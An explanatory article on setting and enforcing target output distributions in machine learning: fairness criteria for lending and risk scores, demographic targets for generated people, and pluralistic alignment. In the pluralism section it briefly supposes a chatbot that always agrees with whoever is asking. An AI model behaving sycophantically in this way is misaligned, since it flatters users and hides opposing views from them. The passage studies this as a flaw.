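# Setting and Enforcing Target Output Distributions in Machine Learning

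## What it means to constrain a system's outputs directly

A machine learning system is a program that works from patterns in data rather than hand-written rules. Some of these systems sort cases, as when a lender's model scores loan applicants. Others, called generative models, produce text or pictures on request. Both kinds produce many results, which together form a pattern, such as how many women get loans or how many pictures of "a doctor" show men. To control such a pattern, people have to choose the one they want, write it as a formula, measure how far the system is from it, and change the system until the gap is small enough. Researchers who studied educational tests wrote down criteria of this sort as early as the 1960s and 70s.

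A small experiment shows why the overall pattern of outputs needs attention separately from the individual outputs. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the invented executives were women. Chance is a poor explanation even for the lowest figure, since a fair coin gives 23 or more heads in 30 tosses only about once in 400 tries. Yet no individual answer was wrong, because the executives were fictional and a woman running a company is a perfectly good answer to the request. Any fault lies in the share of women, and the 180 answers cannot show what that share should have been.

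Unlike invented executives, loan applicants are real people, and each will either repay or not. But with loans too, one refusal is very little evidence of whether a lender refuses women too often.

### The basic terms

Lending and image generation raise many of the same questions, and one vocabulary serves for both.

| Term | Meaning | In lending | In image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | The shares in which a system's outputs fall into categories, over many cases or repeated requests | The model approves 70% of men and 55% of women | Of 100 pictures of "a CEO", 78 show men |
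| Reference distribution | A record of how some real population divides | Census counts of men and women in the lender's region | Labor statistics: women are 33% of US chief executives |
| Target distribution | The shares someone has decided the outputs ought to have | The same approval rate for men and women | Half of the CEO pictures show women |
| Base rate | The share of a group that has the outcome the system predicts | 4% of one group default on their loans, 16% of another | None, strictly: an invented person has no outcome to predict |
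| Pointwise constraint | A requirement that every single output must meet | No loan carries an interest rate above the legal cap | Every picture shows exactly one person |
| Distributional constraint | A requirement on the outputs taken together, which no single output can meet or break | Approval rates for men and women differ by at most five points | Between 45 and 55 of every 100 pictures show women |

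An output distribution is specific to one system and one set of requests. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports on 3,200 images generated from prompts that named no gender, in which an automatic classifier labeled 61.5% of the people as women. That total was misleading because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men. The OpenAI model's share of women also varied a good deal with the wording of the prompt.

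A reference distribution becomes a target only when someone decides that a system's outputs ought to match it. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated images with labor statistics for 75 professions. The two were correlated (0.87), but in stereotypically male professions the generators showed men 8.48 percentage points more often than global labor data would suggest. That gap counts as a failure only if the images ought to match the workforce, and as Zheng and colleagues argue, accurate workforce statistics cannot establish whether they should.

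The last two rows of the table have a neat mathematical relation. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, put both kinds of constraint on a language model into one framework, the first to do so as far as they knew. They give each text x a feature φ(x), equal to 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it does not, and they fix the average of φ over everything the model writes:

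- "every text is about sports" becomes E[φ_sports(x)] = 1.0
- "half the texts mention a female character" becomes E[φ_female(x)] = 0.5

The sports rule constrains every text individually, because an average of zeros and ones can reach 1.0 only if every one of them is a 1. The 0.5 rule constrains only the collection as a whole. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the usual way of steering a language model, which scores outputs one at a time and trains for a higher score, cannot enforce a collective rule like this. Rewarding each text that mentions a woman pushes the share upward, with nothing in the reward to stop it at 50%.

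*Every Sample Counts* (2026), a study of training small language models under constraints, starts from the observation that a model can satisfy a limit on average and still violate it badly on individual outputs. Satisfying the limit on average is not enough when it must hold in every case, as with an interest-rate cap.

### Indirect remedies and the proxy problem

Many attempts to change a pattern work on something other than the pattern itself. The most passive is to wait for better models. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator, and programmers were men in 97% to 100% of the pictures from every version. For OpenAI's GPT-image-1 the figure was 80%, in a sample of only 20 pictures. The four image models in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) drew CEOs as men 77.5% of the time, and a year later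 the six text models made them women 77% to 100% of the time. Pictures and text are different tasks, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but it is hard to read as steady progress toward any particular share.

In lending, the traditional remedy is to remove sensitive attributes, such as an applicant's race or sex, from the model's inputs. This fails when other inputs act as proxies for them.

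Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in group A, of whom 4% would default, and 500 in group B, of whom 16% would. The northern postcode has 450 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and the southern postcode has 50 from A and 450 from B. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. With a model that uses only group membership, the lender approves everyone in A and no one in B. If group membership is removed and only postcode is left, the predicted risk is 5.2% in the north (26 defaults among 500 people) and 14.8% in the south (74 among 500), so the lender approves the north and refuses the south. Approval is then 90% in group A and 10% in group B. Removing group membership cuts the approval gap from 100 percentage points to 80, but it also raises defaults among the 500 borrowers from 20 to 26.

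The postcode here is a proxy, an input that carries information about group membership. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses a similar postcode example. Citing the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, it explains that the problem is so hard to fix because the inputs that reveal group membership are often the same ones that legitimately predict repayment, so removing them reduces accuracy.

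A proxy can also be a combination of many inputs, each only weakly correlated with the attribute. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of a visit to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but the many weak signals in a whole browsing history can together identify it fairly well. With enough inputs, a model that isn't given the attribute will usually infer it from the rest and make essentially the same decisions.

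Lenders know this and screen their inputs. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, writing as a researcher at the online lender Upstart, proposes a test for the purpose. It flags an input if, for some value or range of values, the share of people who belong to the group reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B (the Bayes factor) is the factor by which the odds of membership must rise before the input counts as a proxy. Sharma fixes B rather than T because a flat threshold of 95% would miss proxies for small groups. That threshold requires B = 19 for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma adjusts a flagged input instead of deleting it, using a correction learned from the other inputs, which keeps some of its predictive value.

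In the invented lender's case, 90% of residents in the south belong to group B, against 50% of applicants overall, so the test gives a Bayes factor of 9. With a threshold of 19, the lender would accept postcode as an input and still have an 80-point gap in approvals. This is not a failure on Sharma's terms, because the test is meant to detect covert use of group membership, not unequal results. Even if every input passes, then, the test doesn't guarantee anything about the outputs.

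Real lending data support this. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US platform whose model excludes race and gender. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return from each group. This one earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and 8.3% on loans to men against 9.1% for women. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, again without race and gender. They traced the gaps to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Including race and gender in the model would correct the estimates, but they say it would break US fair-lending law.

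A more thorough kind of cleaning removes every trace of group membership from the model's internal representation, the set of numbers it computes from the inputs on the way to an answer. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried this on five tabular data sets and two chest X-ray tasks. Most of the well-known methods failed to remove the information. Where removal worked, both groups received positive predictions at nearly the same rate, because decisions that depend only on numbers that look alike in the two groups must come out alike too. On one benchmark the gap in positive predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.01, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 because the groups had different base rates. The chance that the model would rank a random positive case above a random negative one dropped from 0.90 to 0.71. Anyone who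 removes group information this way has in effect chosen equal rates of positive predictions as a target, perhaps without noticing.

### Stating the result and imposing it

The direct approach begins from the result. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, described the contrast in general terms. A standard algorithm looks for the model θ that scores highest on some objective f(θ), such as accuracy. A user who dislikes the resulting behavior can only tinker with the objective or with the set of models the algorithm may consider, and hope. Thomas and colleagues let the user write down a measure of bad behavior, g, that is above zero when the behavior is unacceptable, and they require of the algorithm that

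Pr(g(θ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance of failure the user will accept. They tried it on records of 43,303 university students, predicting grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Their own algorithms took as a constraint that the average errors for men and women should lie within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability, and both variants kept to it.

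For the invented lender, a direct constraint might require that approval rates in groups A and B differ by at most 10 points. The postcode rule exceeds that limit by 70 points, so it fails regardless of which inputs it uses. Checking the constraint requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, information the lender deleted. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited could not legally collect race data, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses.

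Once someone has stated a target, there are three places to enforce it.

Before training, engineers can transform the data so that the inputs no longer depend on the group, or rebalance the examples. This approach is attractive because any model can then learn from the resulting data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that these methods often come without strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose. Indirect remedies also change the data, but an intervention is direct when someone can check it against a stated result.

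In constrained training, a model learns its task subject to a limit on its output distribution. This can give the best balance of accuracy and compliance because the model adjusts to both at once. But it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and a given method usually works only with certain types of model.

Post-processing means changing or selecting a trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. A lender can adjust each group's cutoff score, and the operator of an image generator can produce several pictures and choose among them. Post-processing works even when nobody can inspect the model's internals, and it is often the only option for a company that rents its model. *Classification* records the common objection that setting different cutoffs for different groups explicitly uses group membership.

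### The decisions someone has to make

Choosing the place is an engineering matter, and it is only one of several decisions.

1. The target. For the chief executives, the candidates include 33.0% women (the current workforce), 49.8% (the resident population), 50% (equal categories) and no target at all. No data set can pick among them. The choice falls to lawmakers, to the company that runs the system or to the people it affects, and they may well disagree.
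2. The formula. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are both ways of writing "treat the groups alike", and they lead to different loans. Statisticians can write either one down, but have no special authority to choose between them.
3. The measurement. Someone must decide which categories to count, which requests or applicants to sample, and what will serve as the attribute classifier, the program or person that assigns each output to a category. Zheng and colleagues forbade theirs to guess a character's identity from a name or an occupation. Auditors and researchers mostly settle this.
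4. The enforcement. Engineers choose the method, within the limits of what they can get access to.
5. The tolerance, meaning how far the outputs may depart from the target before the system counts as failing. Small differences in wording matter here. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A and allows a slack of 0.2. If the slack is a difference, approvals in group B may fall to 40%. If it is a ratio, as in the "80 percent rule" of US discrimination law, they may fall only to 48%.

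Thomas and colleagues propose that the user of a system set the limit and the acceptable chance of failure, and that the designer build a system that complies. In practice, it is often unclear who should set these numbers. Sharma leaves the choice of B to each lender, and cites interviews in which practitioners complained that regulators had given them no metrics or concrete guidance.

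## Choosing a target for generated people and images

When a generator is far enough off, it misses every plausible target in the same direction. The six language models that made 77% to 100% of their invented chief executives women exceeded the share of women in the current US workforce (33.0%) and in the resident population (49.8%), as well as an even split (50.0%). The choice among these targets affects only the size of the excess.

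The choice of target starts to matter when a system's output is less skewed. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025) compared 100 pictures of hospital chief executives from each of three generators with the real workforce, which is 73.2% men. DALL-E drew 100 men and Midjourney drew 96, so both miss all of the targets. Imagen drew 68, which is 18 points above an even split but only about five points below the workforce figure, a gap that chance alone could easily produce in 100 pictures. When four hospital leadership jobs are pooled, Imagen's output is almost evenly split, at 50.3% men, but that total includes chief nursing officers, 38% of whom were men in Imagen's pictures compared with 9.4% in the real workforce.

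### The candidates

Matching **current job holders** is appealing because anyone who sees enough of the pictures gets an accurate impression of who does the work. It is also close to what users say they want. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked 719 Americans to estimate the gender split in six categories, including chief executives, nurses and thieves. Each person then looked at 11 generated pictures of ten people from one category and picked the most appropriate mix. About 26% chose exactly the mix they believed to be real, 12% put the less common gender in the majority, and 5% chose an even split. Men and women answered similarly.

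Support for exact realism was weakest for chief executives. Only 18% of people preferred a share of men that matched their own estimate, while 43% wanted fewer men than they thought there were, though still a male majority. On average, people believed that 80% of chief executives were men and preferred a share about 14 points lower. Their preferred share of women was therefore roughly 34%, almost exactly the true figure, apparently by accident. So a company that wanted to give users "reality" would have to choose between labor statistics and the public's mistaken estimates. The pictures showed groups of ten, and people may judge a group portrait differently from a long run of single portraits. Richter and colleagues state that preferences don't settle the ethical question.

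A more practical difficulty is that a job title rarely refers to a single workforce. Women are 33.0% of all US chief executives, 26.8% of those who run hospitals and about 10% of those who run Fortune 500 companies. "Scientist" is even more ambiguous. *Newer Is Not Fairer* points out that the broad labor category is 48% women, but physicists are about 20% women and psychologists about 75%, and nobody can tell which of them a given picture shows.

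Matching **residents** avoids this problem, because one set of figures serves for every job in a country. The best argument for it is that everyone who lives in a society has an equal claim to appear in pictures of it. But the pictures then misrepresent who does the work. Small groups also still rarely appear. If the pictures match the resident population, a group that makes up 1% of residents would be missing from a set of 30 about 74% of the time.

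An **equal categories** target gives small groups the same share as large ones and needs no census. For gender it hardly differs from the resident target, but for religion or ethnicity the difference can be very large, and the result depends on the choice of categories. Suppose an auditor assigns 25% each to White, Black, Hispanic and Asian characters. Splitting the Asian category into East Asian and South Asian makes five categories at 20% each, which raises the total Asian share from 25% to 40% with no change in the population. Equal shares also give each member of a small group more weight. If one religion has 2% of residents and another has 60%, each member of the smaller one counts thirty times as much.

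A **minimum share** sets a floor, such as 10% for every group, and leaves the rest of the distribution open. The argument for it is that systematic absence is itself a harm, which the sociologist Gaye Tuchman called "symbolic annihilation" when writing about women in the mass media in 1978. Whoever sets the floor has to decide which groups it covers, how high it is and whose share shrinks to make room. A 10% floor can't be met for eleven groups that don't overlap.

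A **corrective share** is a target deliberately set above a group's actual share of a job, to counter a stereotype. Whoever sets it must state the aim, the size of the correction and which groups' shares shrink. Applying it without regard to context can produce serious errors. Richter and colleagues recall that Google's Gemini produced pictures of Indigenous people in German uniforms from the Second World War, a setting where the historical record already determines much of who should appear.

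The last candidate is **no target**. The case for it is that an invented person cannot be the wrong gender, and a user who wants a woman can ask for one. However, the training data and the developers' other choices still give the system an output distribution, and users who specify nothing will get it. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) treats leaving an exaggerated stereotype in place as one of several design options, with its own effects.

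### Zheng and colleagues' four commitments

These candidate targets are hard to compare because they rest on answers to different questions. Zheng and colleagues distinguish four such questions, which they think an auditor must answer in order.

An auditor first has to say what the shares divide up. Zheng and colleagues call it "representational possibility", the chance to appear in a given role in the society that the prompt names. The shares don't divide up jobs, since nobody gains or loses a position when a model generates a fictional chief executive. The auditor must also declare a purpose. Zheng and colleagues chose ordinary depiction of the present-day world, which excludes historical scenes, material for a particular audience and simulations of a workforce. Purpose alone can decide the verdict. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*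 (2026), 69% of AI-generated eye doctors were men, against 73% in the US profession. The study notes that whether this counts as bias depends on what the picture is for.

Next, the auditor decides whose representation counts, without yet assigning any group a share. The auditor may use population figures only after naming and defending the relationship that makes those people relevant, such as living in the place or holding the job.

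The third commitment sets how much weight each resident gets. If there is no accepted reason to favor one resident over another, each counts equally, and a category's target is its share of the population. The target doesn't depend on the job, so in the United States it is the same for a nurse as for a chief executive. An auditor who rejects equal weights without defending an alternative has no target and can only describe the outputs.

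Choosing a target also requires a source for its numbers. Zheng and colleagues use resident-population statistics, which they call a proxy because residents, citizens and people who feel they belong to a culture are different groups. Only six of the 12 places they studied had usable data on sexual orientation, and only five had usable data on race or ethnicity.

### Residents or job holders?

The preference for residents comes from the second commitment. Zheng and colleagues read the place in "a CEO in the United States" as the society to depict, and the job as what the character does. People belong to that society whether or not they ever had a chance of running a company. Current chief executives, however, are a group shaped by schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, and we can't tell from the 33.0% figure which of those influences were fair. Using that figure as a target means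 aiming to reproduce their combined outcome. Zheng and colleagues accept that aim for uses such as a workforce simulation, but they want someone to declare and defend it.

One reply is that history also shapes resident populations, through borders, migration and decisions about whom to count. Zheng and colleagues concede this, but it does little to weaken their argument. A stronger point in their favor is that the job-holder target, unlike the resident target, keeps a group out of the pictures if employers kept it out of the job.

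The weaker part of the argument is its reading of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the words "in the United States" don't require this reading, and they adopt it as a premise. Someone who takes "a CEO" as a request for a typical member of an existing group starts from a different premise, one that many people share, judging by Richter's respondents. The argument therefore removes the workforce as the automatic default without making residents the default, so either target depends on a declared purpose.

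The equal-weight rule has another limit, which is that it is plausible only for attributes that don't affect who can fill the role. Age does, and nobody wants children to make up the same share of generated chief executives as they do of residents. Zheng and colleagues claim that the attributes they audited (gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation) have nothing to do with who can fill the role. But a Catholic priest must be Catholic, so the resident target would need an exception for religion in that case.

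### From a gap to a charge of unfairness

Even if everyone accepts the resident target, a gap between the target and the output does not by itself show unfairness. Zheng and colleagues list two more premises that the charge needs.

The first is that a model's portrayal of invented people is unfair to the extent that it departs from the best-justified target. Someone who thinks that only a group's near-total absence is unfair would reject this and rank the same models differently.

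The second premise is that the measured score is close to the one that matters. The measurement uses a limited sample of outputs to represent the model's long-run behavior, statistics about residents to represent the public, and the few targets that anyone has examined to represent all those that someone could defend. Collecting more outputs reduces only the sampling error.

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much the last substitution can matter. A model whose chief executives are 77% women is 44.0 points from the workforce, 27.2 from residents and 27.0 from an even split. Replacing one target with another can never move the gap by more than the distance between the two targets, which is 16.8 points for workforce and residents and 0.2 for residents and an even split. Zheng and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for the square root of their own divergence score:

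|d(q, P) − d(q, Q)| ≤ d(P, Q)

where q is the model's output distribution and P and Q are two candidate targets. While several targets remain defensible, they suggest reporting the spread of scores across them instead of a single number.

The share of each group in a set of images also doesn't measure how its members are portrayed. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women in search results for "construction worker" were sexualized caricatures who were almost certainly not doing the job. A set of images like these could meet an equal-category target by being half women and still demean women.

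### What the benchmark found

AP-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built on this reasoning, contains 51,840 outputs. Each of six models completed 8,640 English-language tasks, covering 12 places, six roles, two formats and two kinds of prompt, with 30 repetitions of each combination. One kind of prompt did not mention demographics, while the other required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without specifying them.

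The main results come from the second kind. They are the average divergence from the target across race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Gender is not in this average because the population sources record sex, which is not quite the same.

| Model | Divergence from residents | Divergence from equal categories | Fall in the overall average | Average change in a single comparison |
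|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.046 | 0.279 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.068 | 0.333 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.069 | 0.311 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.068 | 0.355 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.041 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.333 |

These are large gaps. A model that put every character into a single category containing a quarter of residents would score about 0.55. Sampling noise alone would give a model that matched the target exactly a score of no more than about 0.033.

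The last two columns show what happens when only the comparator changes and the outputs stay the same. A typical single comparison, such as the religion of invented people in one role in one country, moves by about 0.3. The overall averages fall by only 0.04 to 0.07 because the increases and decreases largely cancel. With a tolerance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, Zheng and colleagues found that between 12.8% and 40.0% of comparisons switched between passing and failing. The ranking of the models is more stable, with Gemini closest on both measures and only last place changing, from Qwen to Claude.

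The scores come from models that had to fill in four demographic attributes, so they are a poor guide to ordinary stories, and Zheng and colleagues warn against using them that way. When prompts left demographics out, only the gender comparison was usable for all six models, with divergences from 0.116 to 0.291.

### Do skewed pictures change what people believe?

Much of this matters more if pictures affect viewers, and four sets of experiments suggest that they have some effect. Three of the sets used search results and one used AI-generated images.

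In the experiment by Kay and colleagues, people estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they saw a page of eight search results whose gender mix the researchers had manipulated, and estimated again. The second estimates mostly reflected what people already believed. Going from a page with no women to a page with only women raised the estimate by about 7 percentage points. At that rate, going from 33% to 50% women would raise it by little more than one point. People already had a fairly good idea of the real proportions, which may be why the pictures changed their estimates so little.

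The effects were much larger for jobs that people knew nothing about. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four obscure trades, including peruker (wigmaker). Men made up 90% of the people pictured for some trades and half for others. When asked afterwards who was more likely to do the job, participants named a woman 31% of the time after seeing the male-dominated pictures and 58% after the balanced ones. When they then chose between a man and a woman for a job in the trade, the balanced pictures raised the chance of picking the woman by about 25 percentage points.

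Before seeing any pictures, participants assumed that these workers were men. The male-dominated pictures left that assumption roughly unchanged, while the balanced ones overturned it. In a second experiment with 137 people, pictures that were 70% women made participants more likely to expect a woman than they had been at the start. This is the best evidence for a corrective share because it shows that one can work, at least for a few minutes and for a trade with no existing image, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be.

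In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures have more influence than text. They had 423 Americans search Google for either images or written descriptions of 22 occupations, then rate each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Image searchers gave ratings that were on average 0.06 further from neutral. For "model", the average was −0.62 after image searches and −0.32 after text searches. The overall difference is small, and it reflects both that pictures nearly always show a gender and that text often doesn't. A test of unconscious associations gave some evidence of an effect still present three days later, but Guilbeault and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

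*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports the most direct test for generative models. Participants repeatedly chose, from six faces, the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds, they viewed Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, for 1.5 seconds at a time. Choices of White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, they went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (a standardized effect of 0.46), and how long it lasts is unknown.

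Together these experiments give a reason to care about skewed outputs, but they support rival targets about equally well. If viewers treat pictures as evidence about the world, then pictures that exaggerate men's share of a job mislead them, and so do pictures that show an even split where none exists. Someone who wants accurate beliefs should therefore favor matching the gender mix of job holders, while the aim of loosening the link between a job and a gender gives grounds for using residents, equal categories or a corrective share. Viewers may like the resulting pictures less, because Kay and colleagues also found that people rated search results higher when the gender mix fitted the stereotype.

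### Mirroring a population's opinions

A similar proposal exists for opinions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a language model "distributionally pluralistic" with respect to a population G if, for any prompt x, it is as likely to give answer y as a member of that population:

P_model(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

If 60% of a country favors a policy, a model matched to the country's opinions would give answers favoring it 60% of the time. A model could instead set out all the reasonable views in one reply, or take on a particular perspective when asked.

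Their case for pluralism starts from the fact that developers usually train models on human ratings by fitting an average preference and treating disagreement as noise, although the disagreement is often real information about what people value. Distributional pluralism is useful when the model stands in for a population, for instance when researchers try out a survey before paying for real respondents. The task then determines the target, much as simulating a workforce would justify using job holders as the target.

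The case is weaker for a general chatbot, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge most of the reasons. If one person in ten holds a harmful view, a model that matches the population will express it in one answer in ten, unless someone first rules out unreasonable answers. Many questions have no survey data, and it is unclear whose opinions a product used worldwide should reflect. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also raises this last problem, asking whether the population should be global users, a local community, experts or groups that have historically had little say. It adds that matching a population's shares can look neutral while hiding the social processes that produced them. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about workforce statistics.

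Another objection, made in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), is that the proposal scores answers across all users, whereas the replies each person receives depend on what that person has just said. If a country is evenly split on a question and a chatbot always agrees with whoever is asking, half of its answers fall on each side. It then matches the population perfectly, but never shows anyone the opposing view. A developer could prevent this by setting a target for the replies to each kind of user, but could not take those targets from national opinion figures.

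In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training procedure designed to produce such a match, and had early evidence that standard alignment training made models worse at it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) still reports few attempts. A notable one combines several models, each trained to represent one community, and weights them by that community's share of the population, such as the proportions of Democrats and Republicans. This gives the right mix only if each model represents its own community well, a strong assumption that is hard to test.

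## Choosing a criterion for decisions about people

Loan applicants, unlike fictional chief executives, have an outcome to predict, so a target for lending decisions can take account of whether they would repay. A lender could aim to approve the same share of all applicants in each group, or the same share of those who would repay. When repayment rates differ between groups, a lender usually can't do both.

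### Four criteria

In the formulas below, A and B are two groups of applicants. Y = 1 means a person would repay, and Y = 0 means they would default. Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan, and S is the model's score, its estimate of the chance that the person would repay.

Demographic parity, which researchers also call statistical parity or independence, requires the same approval rate in each group:

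P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Demographic parity constrains only the output distribution, requiring the same approval rate in every group. The 80 percent rule in US discrimination law is a looser version of it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. First, a lender could choose borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, and still pass if it approved the same share of each. Second, if a larger share of one group would repay, even a lender who knew exactly who would repay could not approve all of them and refuse everyone else.

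Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that compare people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity covers only the people who would repay. The share of them who get a loan, called the true positive rate, must be the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Equalized odds also requires groups to have the same false positive rate, which is the share of people who would default (Y = 0) who get a loan. Both criteria allow approval rates to differ between groups, and a lender with perfect foresight would always satisfy them.

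Calibration within groups applies to the score instead of the decision. Of the people in each group who receive a score of s, a share s must actually repay:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

If a score is calibrated within each group, a lender has no reason to read it differently for different groups. Calibration doesn't determine approval rates, but a lender can easily violate it by leaving out information. For example, the hypothetical lender that used only postcodes estimated a 5.2% risk of default for everyone in the north, when the true risk there was 4% for group A and 16% for group B.

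### Equal error rates, unequal approvals

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default, so equalized odds holds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would default | 50 | 80 |
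| Approval rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay (precision) | 89% | 67% |

The lender approves 45% of group A and 24% of group B. In general, a group with base rate p has an approval rate of TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds the gap between the groups is therefore

(TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

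When base rates differ, the gap closes only if TPR equals FPR. The model would then approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes it useless. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) has a matching result for a model's internal representation. If base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome class also removes everything that could help predict the outcome.

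A lender that wants demographic parity here has to make some bad decisions, however good its model is. Approving 45% of group B means making 450 loans, and at least 250 would go to people who default, because only 200 people in the group would repay. Approving 24% of group A means refusing at least 260 people who would repay. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends checking for unequal base rates before relying on demographic parity.

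### The COMPAS dispute

Equalized odds also left precision unequal in this example, at 89% and 67%. Requiring equal precision makes the error rates unequal instead. This conflict was behind the best-known dispute in the field.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. The scores were also close to calibrated. Among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. As Raghavan (2024) recounts in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*,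 the two sides disagreed about how to measure bias, not about the data.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with an identity. A positive decision is now a high-risk rating, so a false positive is someone who gets that rating and does not reoffend. In a group with base rate p, correct high-risk ratings make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk. Wrong high-risk ratings make up a share (1 − p)FPR. Precision, or PPV, is the correct ratings divided by all high-risk ratings, so the ratio of wrong to correct ones is

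(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them. With a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, the product of the other two factors is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The false positive rate is then 20% for a group with a base rate of 50% and 5% for a group with a base rate of 20%. Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second.

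In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Under the identity, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance whether "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above 7.

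Northpointe could not have equalized the error rates without giving something up, but it could have given up equal precision, as some of the ProPublica journalists said.

### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without assuming any cutoff. They considered three conditions:

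- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group
- balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group

All three can hold together only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so

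p = px + (1 − p)y, which gives y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

This has to be true for both groups. If their base rates differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody predicts human behavior perfectly, and base rates often differ. Even when base rates are equal, the scheme that is sure to work gives everyone the same score, so it doesn't distinguish between individuals. Even meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where at least one condition fails, and works out how large the violations have to be.

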